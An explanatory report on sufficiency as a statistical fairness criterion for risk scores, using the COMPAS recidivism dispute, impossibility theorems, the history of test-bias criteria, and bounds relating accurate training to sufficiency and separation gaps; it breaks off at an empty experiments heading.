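# Sufficiency as a fairness criterion for predictive scores: its link to calibration and the case against it as a measure of bias

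## Risk scores, groups and the COMPAS dispute

Sufficiency is a statistical criterion of fairness for predictive scores. A score meets it when, among people with the same score, the predicted outcome occurs equally often in every group. If 60% of the white defendants who score 7 are arrested again within two years, then 60% of the black defendants who score 7 should be too. Some writers hold that a fair score must have this property. Others reply that a score can have it and still discriminate. The disagreement became widely known in 2016 through COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* dates the rapid growth of the whole literature to that episode.

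COMPAS produces a risk score, a number expressing how likely a given outcome is for a person. Banks score the chance of default in the same way, and hospitals the chance of disease. To use the score for a decision, somebody must pick a threshold, the score at which the decision changes, for example from release to detention. Here, "flagged" means past the threshold. Groups often differ in their base rate, the share of the group in which the outcome occurs, and most of the dispute stems from this difference.

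### Two ways to count a mistake

Once a threshold is set, each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they were flagged and whether they had the outcome. In an invented example, the outcome is rearrest and there are two groups of 300 people each. In the first group, a court flags 200 people, of whom 160 are rearrested, and 20 of the 100 people not flagged are also rearrested. In the second group, the court flags 100 people, of whom 80 are rearrested, and 40 of the 200 people not flagged are also rearrested. Each cell below gives the number for the first group, followed by the number for the second.

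| | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positives: 160 / 80 | false positives: 40 / 20 |
| Not flagged | false negatives: 20 / 40 | true negatives: 80 / 160 |

Reading along the rows gives two rates. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people in whom the outcome occurs. It is 160 out of 200 in the first group and 80 out of 100 in the second, or 80% in both. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged people in whom the outcome occurs. It is 20 out of 100 in the first group and 40 out of 200 in the second, or 20% in both. For a yes-or-no prediction, sufficiency requires only that each of these rates be equal across groups, so this flag satisfies it exactly.

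Reading down the columns, however, shows that the error rates differ between the groups. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of people *without* the outcome whom the court flagged, is 40 out of 120 (33%) in the first group and 20 out of 180 (11%) in the second. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of people *with* the outcome whom the court did not flag, is higher in the second group, at 40 out of 120 (33%) compared with 20 out of 180 (11%) in the first. People without the outcome are therefore three times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

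Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, links the row rates to the judge's viewpoint and the column rates to the defendant's. A judge knows whether a defendant was flagged and wants to know the chance of rearrest, while an innocent defendant wants to know the chance of being flagged.

Some well-known texts confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by everyone predicted to have it. That is the false discovery rate, or 1 − PPV. In the example it is 20% in both groups, so this definition hides the disparity in false positive rates. It would also mean that equal PPVs guarantee equal "false positive rates", so the conflict that the same entry goes on to describe could never arise. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020)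 correctly explains that both kinds of measure count the same false positives, but as shares of different totals.

### What each side found in Broward County

Northpointe, a company later renamed Equivant, made COMPAS. The tool does not use race as an input. Its recidivism scale runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

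ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Arrest is a faulty record of offending. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag because Northpointe's guide for practitioners said that supervising agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

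ProPublica had a full two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. The table gives the rates for the 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants among them, calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False omission rate | 35.0% | 28.8% |
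| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The newsroom's report focused on the last two rows. Of the 1,795 black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 had a score of 5 or more, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who were not arrested again. Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants had a low score far more often than black defendants. The newsroom concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

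Northpointe's answer rested on the PPV row. As Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reports, the company argued that the right test was predictive parity, meaning equal PPV across groups, and showed that COMPAS passed it at the thresholds of interest. ProPublica's own figures bear this out. A flag was followed by a new arrest in 63% of black and 59% of white cases, and if anything the small difference suggests that the flag was slightly too lenient on black defendants. (Someone who divided by the number flagged would get "false positive rates" of 37% for black and 41% for white defendants, and would report the disparity backwards.)

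In September 2016, three criminologists with no stake in the product, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed 5,278 of the black and white defendants and compared rearrest rates within each risk category. The rates were 29% for white and 35% for black defendants at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. They then tested for bias using regressions from educational testing. With only age and sex held fixed, black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of a new arrest that white defendants had. When the COMPAS score was added, the ratio fell to 1.09, no longer statistically distinguishable from 1, and the score predicted rearrest about equally steeply for both races. They concluded that a given score corresponds to roughly the same likelihood of recidivism whatever the defendant's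 race.

ProPublica had also run a regression and got the opposite result. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later recidivism. Flores and colleagues found this model odd because it uses a later event to predict an earlier score. But like the column comparison, it holds the outcome fixed and compares scores, whereas the models Flores and colleagues used hold the score fixed and compare outcomes.

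Some of their other objections are stronger. COMPAS's recidivism scales were meant for people on probation or parole, and ProPublica had studied only defendants awaiting trial. The reporters had also merged three risk categories into two, but this matters less than it seems to. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates dropped to 14% for black and 5% for white defendants, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio than before. Chouldechova found that the error rates were unbalanced at every possible threshold.

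The exact percentages deserve some caution because the data contain errors. ProPublica checked 400 matched records and found 3.75% of them wrong, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the data sets built for the two-year analysis. The dispute did not depend on the exact percentages, though. Both sides used much the same records, and both sets of figures were correct, but one side had divided by the number of people with each outcome and the other by the number with each score.

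COMPAS approximately met sufficiency. The PPVs for black and white defendants differ by four points and the false omission rates by six. Part of the second gap may arise because the low category covers four different scores, and black defendants in it could have scores nearer the top of that range. Chouldechova compared the races at each of the ten scores and judged that they approximately matched.

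### Why equal predictive values bring unequal error rates

The pattern in Broward County follows from a short piece of algebra. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome occurs in pN of them, and the flag catches a share 1 − FNR of those, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. The PPV fixes how many false positives come with each true positive, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. At a PPV of 80%, that is one for every four. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

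FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the first invented group, p is 0.6, so the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.889, or 33%. In the second, p is 0.4, so it is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.667, or 11%. Both results match the direct count.

Chouldechova used this identity to prove that if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. When the last two factors are equal across groups, the false positive rates differ in proportion to the first factor, the odds of the outcome. In Broward County those odds were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for both races, the black false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9. The lower false negative rate among black defendants raised it, and their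 slightly higher PPV lowered it a little.

The conflict disappears if base rates are equal, because the first factor is then the same in both groups, or if prediction is perfect, because there are then no errors to distribute. A third exception is a flag that is given only to people who have the outcome but misses, say, half of them in each group. Its PPV is 100% and its error rates are equal in both groups, whatever the base rates. But if the base rates differ, so do its false omission rates, because a larger share of unflagged people have the outcome in the group with the higher base rate. The flag therefore fails sufficiency, which requires equal false omission rates as well as equal PPVs.

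Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem that applies to scores directly, without a threshold. It involves three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, a fraction r of the people with score r have the outcome. The second is that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people with the outcome do too. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

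The core of the proof fits in a few lines. Call the average score of people without the outcome x, and that of people with it y. By the second and third conditions, x and y are the same for both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so for each group

(1 − p)x + py = p

That is the equation of a straight line in x and y. If the base rates are equal, the two groups share one line, and any point on it satisfies both equations. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1.

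Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. This result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a parole board working by intuition as well as to software. They declined to recommend one condition over another, but said that a risk tool clearly has to be calibrated within groups and that it may still be important to know when it violates the other two conditions.

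Miconi added another quantity to the conflict, the ratio of people flagged to people who have the outcome. In ProPublica's data this ratio is about 1.14 for black defendants, meaning more were flagged than rearrested, and about 0.88 for white defendants. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the ratio cannot be equal across groups if both row rates are equal, or if both column rates are.

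### An older argument about tests

Machine learning researchers now sort most of these criteria into three categories. Independence holds when the score has the same distribution in every group. Separation holds when the score is independent of group given the true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, which is what ProPublica looked for. Sufficiency holds when the outcome is independent of group given the score. Both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues defended something close to sufficiency.

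The ideas are much older than the names. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American psychologists began to ask whether entrance and hiring tests discriminated by race. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, gave the first quantitative definition. If a college uses one line to predict students' grades from their scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), the test is biased for a group when the predictions for its members are consistently too high or too low. Cleary applied this definition to black and white students at three integrated colleges. She found no significant difference between the groups' lines at the two colleges in the east. She did find one at the third, in the southwest, where the test predicted higher grades for black students than they earned and so, by her definition, was slightly biased in their favour.

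Cleary's criterion is closely related to sufficiency but not equivalent to it. She looked at average errors around a straight line, whereas sufficiency concerns the full distribution of outcomes at each score. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), the two coincide when her condition holds for every group and scores and outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The regressions that Flores and colleagues ran on COMPAS come from the same testing tradition.

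Critics in the early 1970s objected that Cleary had ignored the unequal error rates that appear when groups have different base rates. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group, a ratio that Miconi later computed for COMPAS. The same year, Richard Darlington rewrote the rival definitions as correlations and proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or group and outcome are uncorrelated. The theorems of 2016 and 2017 allow essentially the same exceptions.

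Robert Linn described equal PPV as a possible criterion in 1973, without endorsing it. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered it together with its counterpart for people the test rejects. Together, the two criteria are equivalent to sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that research on such formulas then nearly stopped. Nancy Cole, who had proposed her own criterion in 1973, concluded in 2001 that the field had never agreed on how to determine whether a test is fair.

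## What sufficiency requires and how it differs from calibration

Write R for a person's score, A for their group and Y for the outcome, where Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs. A score satisfies sufficiency when

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r)

for every score r and every group a in which that score occurs. The left side is the outcome rate among members of group a who have score r. The right side is the rate among everyone who has score r. If the two are always equal, a lender who knows an applicant's score learns nothing more about the chance of default by finding out the applicant's group. Hence the name: for the purpose of prediction, the score is sufficient and group membership adds nothing to it. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, describe this as a score having the same predictive meaning in every group.

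Sufficiency compares only people who share a score, so it doesn't constrain how many members of each group get each score. One group can cluster near the top of the scale and another near the bottom. If the groups have no scores in common, the criterion holds trivially because there is nothing to compare. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, give the example of a score that assigns everyone their group's base rate. This score satisfies sufficiency but doesn't distinguish between members of the same group.

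Sufficiency rules out independence whenever base rates differ between groups. If both held, each score would have the same outcome rate in every group, and every group would have the same distribution of scores. Averaging the outcome rates over that distribution would give every group the same base rate, which contradicts the assumption that base rates differ.

### The two halves for a yes-or-no prediction

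For a yes-or-no flag, sufficiency requires both predictive parity and equal false omission rates across groups. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) treat each condition as a relaxation of sufficiency and report that Northpointe appealed to both in defending COMPAS.

Predictive parity is weaker than sufficiency. Suppose a court flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 80 of the 100 reoffend in each group. The positive predictive value is 80% in both. Each group also has 100 unflagged people, of whom 10 reoffend in the first group and 40 in the second. The flag satisfies predictive parity but fails sufficiency, because an unflagged person from the second group is four times as likely to reoffend as one from the first.

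The two halves together also determine how many people end up flagged. In any group,

base rate = (share flagged × PPV) + (share unflagged × false omission rate)

If the PPV is 80% and the false omission rate 20% in every group, two-thirds of a group with a base rate of 60% must be flagged, and one-third of a group with a base rate of 40%. Predictive parity alone restricts these shares much less, because the false omission rate can differ between groups. In the court example, the base rates are 45% and 60%, yet the court flags half of each group.

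### From calibration to sufficiency and back

Calibration within groups, one of the three conditions in the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, asks for more than sufficiency does. It requires that

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

for every score r and every group a in which that score occurs. The score must therefore be a number from 0 to 1, and it must equal the outcome rate in each group.

Calibration within groups implies sufficiency. If the outcome rate at score r is r in every group, then the overall rate at that score is also r, because it is an average of the group rates. Each group's rate therefore equals the overall rate, as sufficiency requires.

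A score can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated, most obviously because it need not be a probability. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a risk score may be a decile, a number from 1 to 10 that places a person in one of ten ranked bands. COMPAS scores are deciles. A COMPAS score of 7 cannot equal anybody's chance of rearrest, but the scores can still satisfy sufficiency, which requires only that black and white defendants with the same score are rearrested at the same rate.

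*Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) applies sufficiency to insurance premiums, which are even further from probabilities. Because the outcome is an amount of money instead of a yes or no, matching a single rate is not enough for strict sufficiency. Among customers who pay the same premium, the entire distribution of outcomes must be the same in every group. The article also gives a version based on averages, in which customers who pay the same premium should have equal expected benefits whatever their group.

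Even a score between 0 and 1 can satisfy sufficiency and be badly misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an extreme example in which each person's score is one minus their true risk, meaning the outcome rate among all people with the same known characteristics, including group. Someone with a true risk of 0.9 therefore scores 0.1. Among people who score 0.1, the outcome occurs for 90% of those in each group, so sufficiency holds exactly. But the ranking is backwards. If the outcome were loan default, a bank that refused the applicants with the highest scores would turn away its safest customers.

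Relabelling fixes this by replacing each score r with the outcome rate among everyone who has it, P(Y = 1 | R = r). If the original score is sufficient, each group's rate at that score equals the overall rate, so the new score is calibrated within groups. Two old scores with the same outcome rate merge into one new score, which is still calibrated because every group had that rate at both. In the backward example, relabelling turns 0.1 into 0.9 and corrects the ranking. Benger and Ligett state that calibration within groups implies sufficiency, and that the converse holds up to a relabelling of the score.

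Relabeling works only if the score was already sufficient. In the figures from Flores and colleagues, a label of 0.74 would be nearly right for both races in the high-risk category. In the low-risk category, the rates for the two races differ by six percentage points, so no single label fits both as closely.

Readers have to watch for the difference because many authors use "calibration" for both properties. "Predictive parity" has two uses as well.

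| Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova | calibration | sufficiency |
| Corbett-Davies and Goel | calibration | sufficiency |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | calibration within groups | calibration within groups |
| Liu and colleagues | calibration | calibration within groups |
| Chouldechova | predictive parity | equal PPV |
| Benger and Ligett | predictive parity | equal PPV and equal false omission rate |

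So when Chouldechova writes that COMPAS is approximately well calibrated by race, she means that it approximately satisfies sufficiency, not that 70% of the people with a score of 7 reoffend. Liu and colleagues define "group calibration" in their abstract as what this report calls sufficiency, but they distinguish the two in their main text. In an earlier paper, *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett call sufficiency equivalent to calibration within subgroups when the outcome is yes or no, which is true only after the scores are relabelled.

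### Women and men with a COMPAS score of seven

COMPAS comes close to satisfying sufficiency for race in Broward County, but not for gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted reoffending rates by score for the men and women in the county's data. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point difference held across the range of scores.

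This is because the score does not take gender into account, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. The score therefore overstates the risk for women. A judge who used it with a single threshold would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

Relabelling the sevens with their overall rate of reoffending would not help, because that rate is too high for the women and too low for the men. Separate labels for women and men would work, but the tool would then have to take gender into account. Some places accept this. Wisconsin uses gender-specific risk tools, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016) on the ground that it promotes accuracy. Corbett-Davies and Goel also report anecdotal evidence that some judges elsewhere mentally discount the stated risk for women.

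So whether a score is sufficient depends on which groups one compares. Chouldechova mentions a second tool with the same pattern, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which the American federal courts developed for supervising people after conviction. Initial studies suggested it met the criterion for race but not for gender.

A score can also satisfy sufficiency for race and for gender separately but not for the two combined. Suppose that 100 white men, 100 black men, 100 white women and 100 black women all score 7, and that 70 of the white men, 50 of the black men, 50 of the white women and 70 of the black women reoffend. The rate is then 60% for each race and 60% for each gender. But it is 70% for black women and 50% for black men, so gender still helps predict reoffending among black defendants who score 7.

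### How a threshold can destroy predictive parity

Courts and banks usually act on a flag for scores above a cut-off. Even when a score is perfectly calibrated within groups, the flag can fail predictive parity. Suppose one group has 100 people with a score of 0.6 and 100 with a score of 0.9, while another has 100 people with a score of 0.6 and nobody higher. A cut-off of 0.5 flags them all. The outcome occurs in 60 + 90 = 150 of the 200 people in the first group, a PPV of 75%, and in 60 of the 100 in the second, a PPV of 60%.

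The PPVs differ even though the scores are calibrated. With a calibrated score, a group's PPV is the average score of its flagged members, and the first group has more people far above the cut-off. The flag doesn't show whether someone scored 0.6 or 0.9, so group membership becomes informative again, because a flagged person may well have scored 0.9 if they are in the first group but cannot have if they are in the second.

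Benger and Ligett point out that independence and separation still hold when a cut-off turns scores into decisions. Independence means that the score has the same distribution in both groups, so the share of people above any cut-off is also the same. Separation means that the distribution is the same in both groups among people with the outcome, and likewise among people without it, so the error rates match at any cut-off. Sufficiency can be lost when a cut-off is applied, even if the scores are the true risks, but Baumann and colleagues, and later Benger and Ligett, worked out decision rules that restore it.

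Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at every cut-off of 5 or higher, including those that mattered in the dispute. If the cut-off is low enough, however, the PPVs for black and white defendants must differ. When everyone is flagged, each group's PPV equals its base rate, and the two groups have different base rates.

Equal PPVs do not show that the score is sufficient, either. Suppose that in each of two groups, half of the flagged people score 6 and half score 8. In the first group, 50% of those who score 6 and 90% of those who score 8 reoffend. In the second, the rates are 60% and 80%. The PPV is 70% in both groups, but the score is not sufficient because the groups reoffend at different rates at each score. Comparing the groups at each score therefore gives stronger evidence of sufficiency than comparing their PPVs at one threshold.

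The distinction between a score and a flag also limits what the impossibility theorems rule out. Chouldechova's theorem concerns the PPV and error rates of the same flag, so a score that is calibrated within groups can still produce a flag with equal error rates. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups of 50 people, in which the outcome occurs in 40 members of the first group and 10 of the second.

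The flag in this example marks everyone who has the outcome, along with 2 of the 10 people without it in the first group and 8 of the 40 in the second. In both groups, the false negative rate is zero and the false positive rate is 20%. A score could assign 40/42, or about 0.95, to flagged people in the first group, 10/18, or about 0.56, to those in the second, and 0 to everyone else. This score is calibrated within groups, and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the flag. The PPVs are 95% and 56%, so the flag fails predictive parity, as Chouldechova's theorem requires. According to the post, such a match is unlikely in practice because the score would have to allow exactly the same pair of error rates in both groups.

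### More than two classes

The definition of sufficiency applies unchanged to predictions with more than two possible values, such as when hospitals sort patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases or banks sort borrowers into credit tiers. Among patients whom a model labels urgent, for example, the proportions who turn out to be routine, urgent and emergency cases must be the same in every group.

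Predictive parity needs more adaptation, because its usual form concerns only the positive prediction. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, found no version of it for several classes in the literature and proposed one. Writing Ŷ for the predicted class, they require that

P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, A = a) = P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, A = b)

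for every class k and every pair of groups a and b. In other words, whichever class the model predicts, the prediction must be correct equally often in each group.

With only two classes, this condition covers unflagged people as well as flagged ones, so it is the same as full sufficiency and stricter than ordinary predictive parity. With three or more classes it is weaker than sufficiency, as Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores which class people actually belong to when the prediction is wrong. Suppose that 70% of the patients labelled urgent are urgent in each of two groups. In the first group the other 30% are emergencies, and in the second they are routine cases. The condition holds for that label, but errors among patients labelled urgent are far more dangerous in the first group.

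Grazioso and colleagues measure a violation as the largest difference between any two groups in any class, so 0 means parity and 1 is the worst possible result. They treat each combination of attributes, such as gender and nationality, as a separate group. An earlier measure by Purificato and colleagues adds up the shares of correct predictions over all classes before comparing groups, so a low share in one class can offset a high share in another.

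Auditors often avoid the multi-class problem by taking one class at a time and merging all the others into "the rest". Grazioso and colleagues tested this shortcut with random forests, which combine many decision trees. They sorted American census records into three classes by income and education, and compared results by sex. They also used data on students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated, and compared four groups based on gender and international status. The table gives the violations of predictive parity, averaged over ten test samples.

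| | All three classes together | Each class against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.065 | 0.038, 0.046, 0.039 |
| Students | 0.633 | 0.375, 0.528, 0.328 |

The shortcut gave a smaller violation every time. When Grazioso and colleagues also trained new two-class models, the violation for dropping out fell to 0.235, about 0.40 below the three-class result.

Part of this pattern, however, follows from the arithmetic. Merging the other classes after the model has made its predictions does not change how often a prediction of the chosen class is correct, so the three figures on the right measure the same class-by-class differences that the new measure uses. The new measure takes the largest difference in each test sample and then averages across samples, so it can never be lower than any of the three. An auditor who checked only one class of students could have reported 0.33 instead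 of 0.63, but one who checked all three and reported the largest figure would have reported 0.53.

A worst-case measure also gives full weight to small groups, whose rates can vary widely by chance. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs*, Benger and Ligett warn that giving rare cases too much weight can introduce statistical bias, but they also note that averages have the opposite drawback of giving small groups little weight. The sufficiency gap that Liu and colleagues use is such an average.

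## The sufficiency gap and why ordinary training keeps it small

Few real scores satisfy sufficiency exactly. COMPAS came close for race but missed by much more for gender. Liu and colleagues defined the sufficiency gap to measure how far a score is from satisfying it. They also proved that a model trained only to predict well will have a small gap if it predicts nearly as well as the data allow.

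### Measuring the departure

Let X be the features that a model uses, such as age and prior arrests, and let f(X) be the score it computes from them, which the previous section called R. The sufficiency gap is

suf(A) = E[ | E[Y | f(X)] − E[Y | f(X), A] | ]

where E stands for an average. Because Y is either 0 or 1, E[Y | f(X)] is the outcome rate among everyone with a given score, and E[Y | f(X), A] is the rate among members of one group with that score. So for each person, one takes the difference between the two rates at that person's score, ignores its sign, and averages over the population.

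Suppose everybody has the same score, and the outcome occurs for 50% of one group and 30% of the other. The sufficiency gap then depends on how large the groups are.

| | Groups of equal size | 90% in the first group, 10% in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Overall outcome rate | 40% | 48% |
| First group's own gap | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Second group's own gap | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.10 | 0.036 |

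The groups' rates differ by 20 points in both columns, but the gap is almost two-thirds smaller when one group is small. The overall rate is then close to the larger group's rate, and the few people in the smaller group, whose rate is far from it, have little effect on the average. With two groups, the gap at each score is 2w(1 − w) times the difference in rates, where w is the share of people with that score who belong to the first group. Liu and colleagues therefore also define a gap for a single group, suf(a; A), which averages only over the members of group a and is shown in the second and third rows of the table.

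Their calibration gap compares each group's outcome rate with the score itself:

cal(A) = E[ | f(X) − E[Y | f(X), A] | ]

If the shared score is 0.4 and the groups are equal in size, the calibration gap is also 0.10. If the score is 0.6 instead, the two groups' outcome rates differ from it by 0.10 and 0.30, so the calibration gap rises to 0.20. The sufficiency gap stays at 0.10 because changing the score's value doesn't change which people share it.

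Neither gap shows the direction of the error. A gap of 0.10 may mean that the score overstates or understates the risk of black defendants. Errors in opposite directions at low and high scores add up instead of cancelling. The rates are needed to determine which group the score disadvantages.

The estimate also depends on the choice of bins. When a score can take thousands of values, few people share the same one, so Liu and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and compared outcome rates within each. This can create a gap where none exists. If one group's members in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 all score 0.41 and the other's all score 0.49, their outcome rates will differ by eight percentage points even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Wide bins can also hide a real gap if a group's rate is too high at one end of the bin and too low at the other.

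Chance also inflates the estimate, because random differences between groups don't cancel out when their absolute values are averaged. In a bin of 180 people, split evenly between two groups that both have a true outcome rate of 50%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03. Liu and colleagues left the effect of the number of bins to later work. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, report a smoothed calibration error alongside the binned one for this sort of reason.

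### How accurate prediction limits the gap

Ordinary training, which Liu and colleagues call unconstrained learning, searches a class of models for the one with the lowest average loss on past cases, without any fairness constraint. A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. Squared loss, for instance, is (f(X) − Y)², so a score of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09 if the outcome occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't.

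Liu and colleagues compare the trained model with what they call the calibrated Bayes score, the outcome rate among people who have the same features and belong to the same group:

f*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a]

The Bayes score is the "true risk" in Corbett-Davies and Goel's backward example. No other score based on the same information has a lower expected loss, though its predictions are still imperfect because people who look identical in the data can have different outcomes. It is calibrated within groups and so satisfies sufficiency. The excess risk of any other score is its expected loss minus that of the Bayes score.

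The main theorem puts a ceiling on both gaps:

suf(A) and cal(A) ≤ 4 × √(excess risk / κ)

The constant κ is 1 for squared loss and about 2.9 for logistic loss measured in bits. For a single group, the upper bound is 2 × √(excess risk / (κ × the group's share of the population)), so it is looser for smaller groups.

For squared loss, such a ceiling exists because the excess risk equals the average squared distance between people's scores and their Bayes scores. Among members of one group who share a score, the outcome rate is the average of their Bayes scores. Averaging cannot increase the squared distance, so the average squared distance between scores and group outcome rates is at most the excess risk. The calibration gap is the average absolute distance between the same scores and rates, which never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance, so the gap is at most √(excess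 risk).

The sufficiency gap replaces the score with the overall outcome rate at that score. This rate is the average of the group rates, so it is the single number closest to them in squared distance. The replacement therefore cannot increase the distance, and the same upper bound holds.

This derivation gives a constant of 1 for the sufficiency gap, while the longer one by Liu and colleagues gives 4. It also gives 1 for a single group, which settles a small discrepancy in their paper, where the theorem has 2 and the appendix that derives it has 4. The constant can't go below 1, as the earlier example shows. If everyone in two equal groups scores 0.4 and the Bayes scores are 0.5 and 0.3, the excess risk is 0.1² = 0.01. Its square root is 0.10, which equals the sufficiency gap. The published bound, with its constant of 4, would be 0.40.

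A much better model, with an excess risk of 0.0001, has a sufficiency gap of at most 0.01, or 0.04 by the published formula. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, the group's own gap is at most about 0.03 (0.06 by the published formula). For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 0.10 (0.20 by the published formula), so a model that is excellent on average can still be off by ten percentage points for a small minority.

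Under squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess risk of a trained model into three parts. The first comes from having too few examples and shrinks with more data. The second comes from using a class of models too rigid to fit the real pattern and shrinks with a more flexible class. The third is the variation in Bayes scores among people who have the same features but belong to different groups. Collecting more data does not reduce this part unless the data include new features.

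COMPAS illustrates this last part because its score does not take gender into account. But even when a model doesn't use the group as an input, this part is small if the other features nearly reveal the group or if the group adds little to the prediction once those features are known.

The ceiling shrinks with the square root of the excess risk, so cutting the excess risk to a hundredth only cuts the ceiling to a tenth. Liu and colleagues proved that no better ceiling is possible in the worst case. They constructed a problem in which each person is a point on a circle and the chance of the outcome rises steadily from 25% on one side to 75% on the opposite side. The learner has to estimate the direction of the rise from n examples. A random line through the centre divides the points into two groups.

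If the learner's estimated direction is slightly tilted, it gives the same score to pairs of points whose true chances differ. Where the line between the groups separates such a pair, the groups have different outcome rates at the same score. Halving the tilt halves the gap but cuts the excess risk to a quarter, so the gap scales with the square root of the excess risk. With n examples, the excess risk falls like 1/n and the gaps only like 1/√n, and no other way of choosing a score from the same class does substantially better. In a variant where a small group makes up a share p of the population, that group's gap falls like 1/√(pn), so it depends roughly on the number of examples from that group. A lender with a million records but only 400 from one minority can expect about the same gap for that minority as if it had 400 records in total.

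Under the theorem, a low excess risk guarantees a small sufficiency gap, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, the score from the previous section that gives everyone their group's base rate has a sufficiency gap of zero, even though its excess risk can be high.

### Why the separation gap stays open

Liu and colleagues define the separation gap in the same spirit. Among people with the same outcome, it compares a group's average score with the average score of everyone, and then averages the absolute differences. For this gap they proved a floor instead of a ceiling:

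separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2 × √(excess risk / κ)

Q is the average distance between the groups' base rates and the overall base rate. C is the share of the variance in outcomes that even the Bayes score does not explain.

Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 60% and 40%, so that Q is 0.10, and no other features are available. The Bayes score is then the group's base rate. Among people who have the outcome, members of the first group score 0.6 and members of the second score 0.4. The first group makes up 60% of these people, so their average score is 0.52. The two groups' scores differ from this average by 0.08 and 0.12, and the weighted average of these differences is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.096. The result is the same among people without the outcome. Since C is 0.96, the floor is also 0.096, and this score, which has a sufficiency gap of zero, meets it exactly.

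Better features lower the floor, which would be 0.05 if they explained half of the variance and zero if they allowed perfect prediction. Better training on the *same* features raises the floor, because the amount subtracted from C × Q shrinks as the excess risk falls. Only the guaranteed minimum rises, so the actual separation gap need not grow at every step. A similar floor, without the factor C, applies to the independence gap, the average distance between a group's mean score and the overall mean.

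Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that calibrated scores cannot have a separation gap of zero in such cases. The new result quantifies how far apart the average scores must be.

### Experiments on incomes and rearrests

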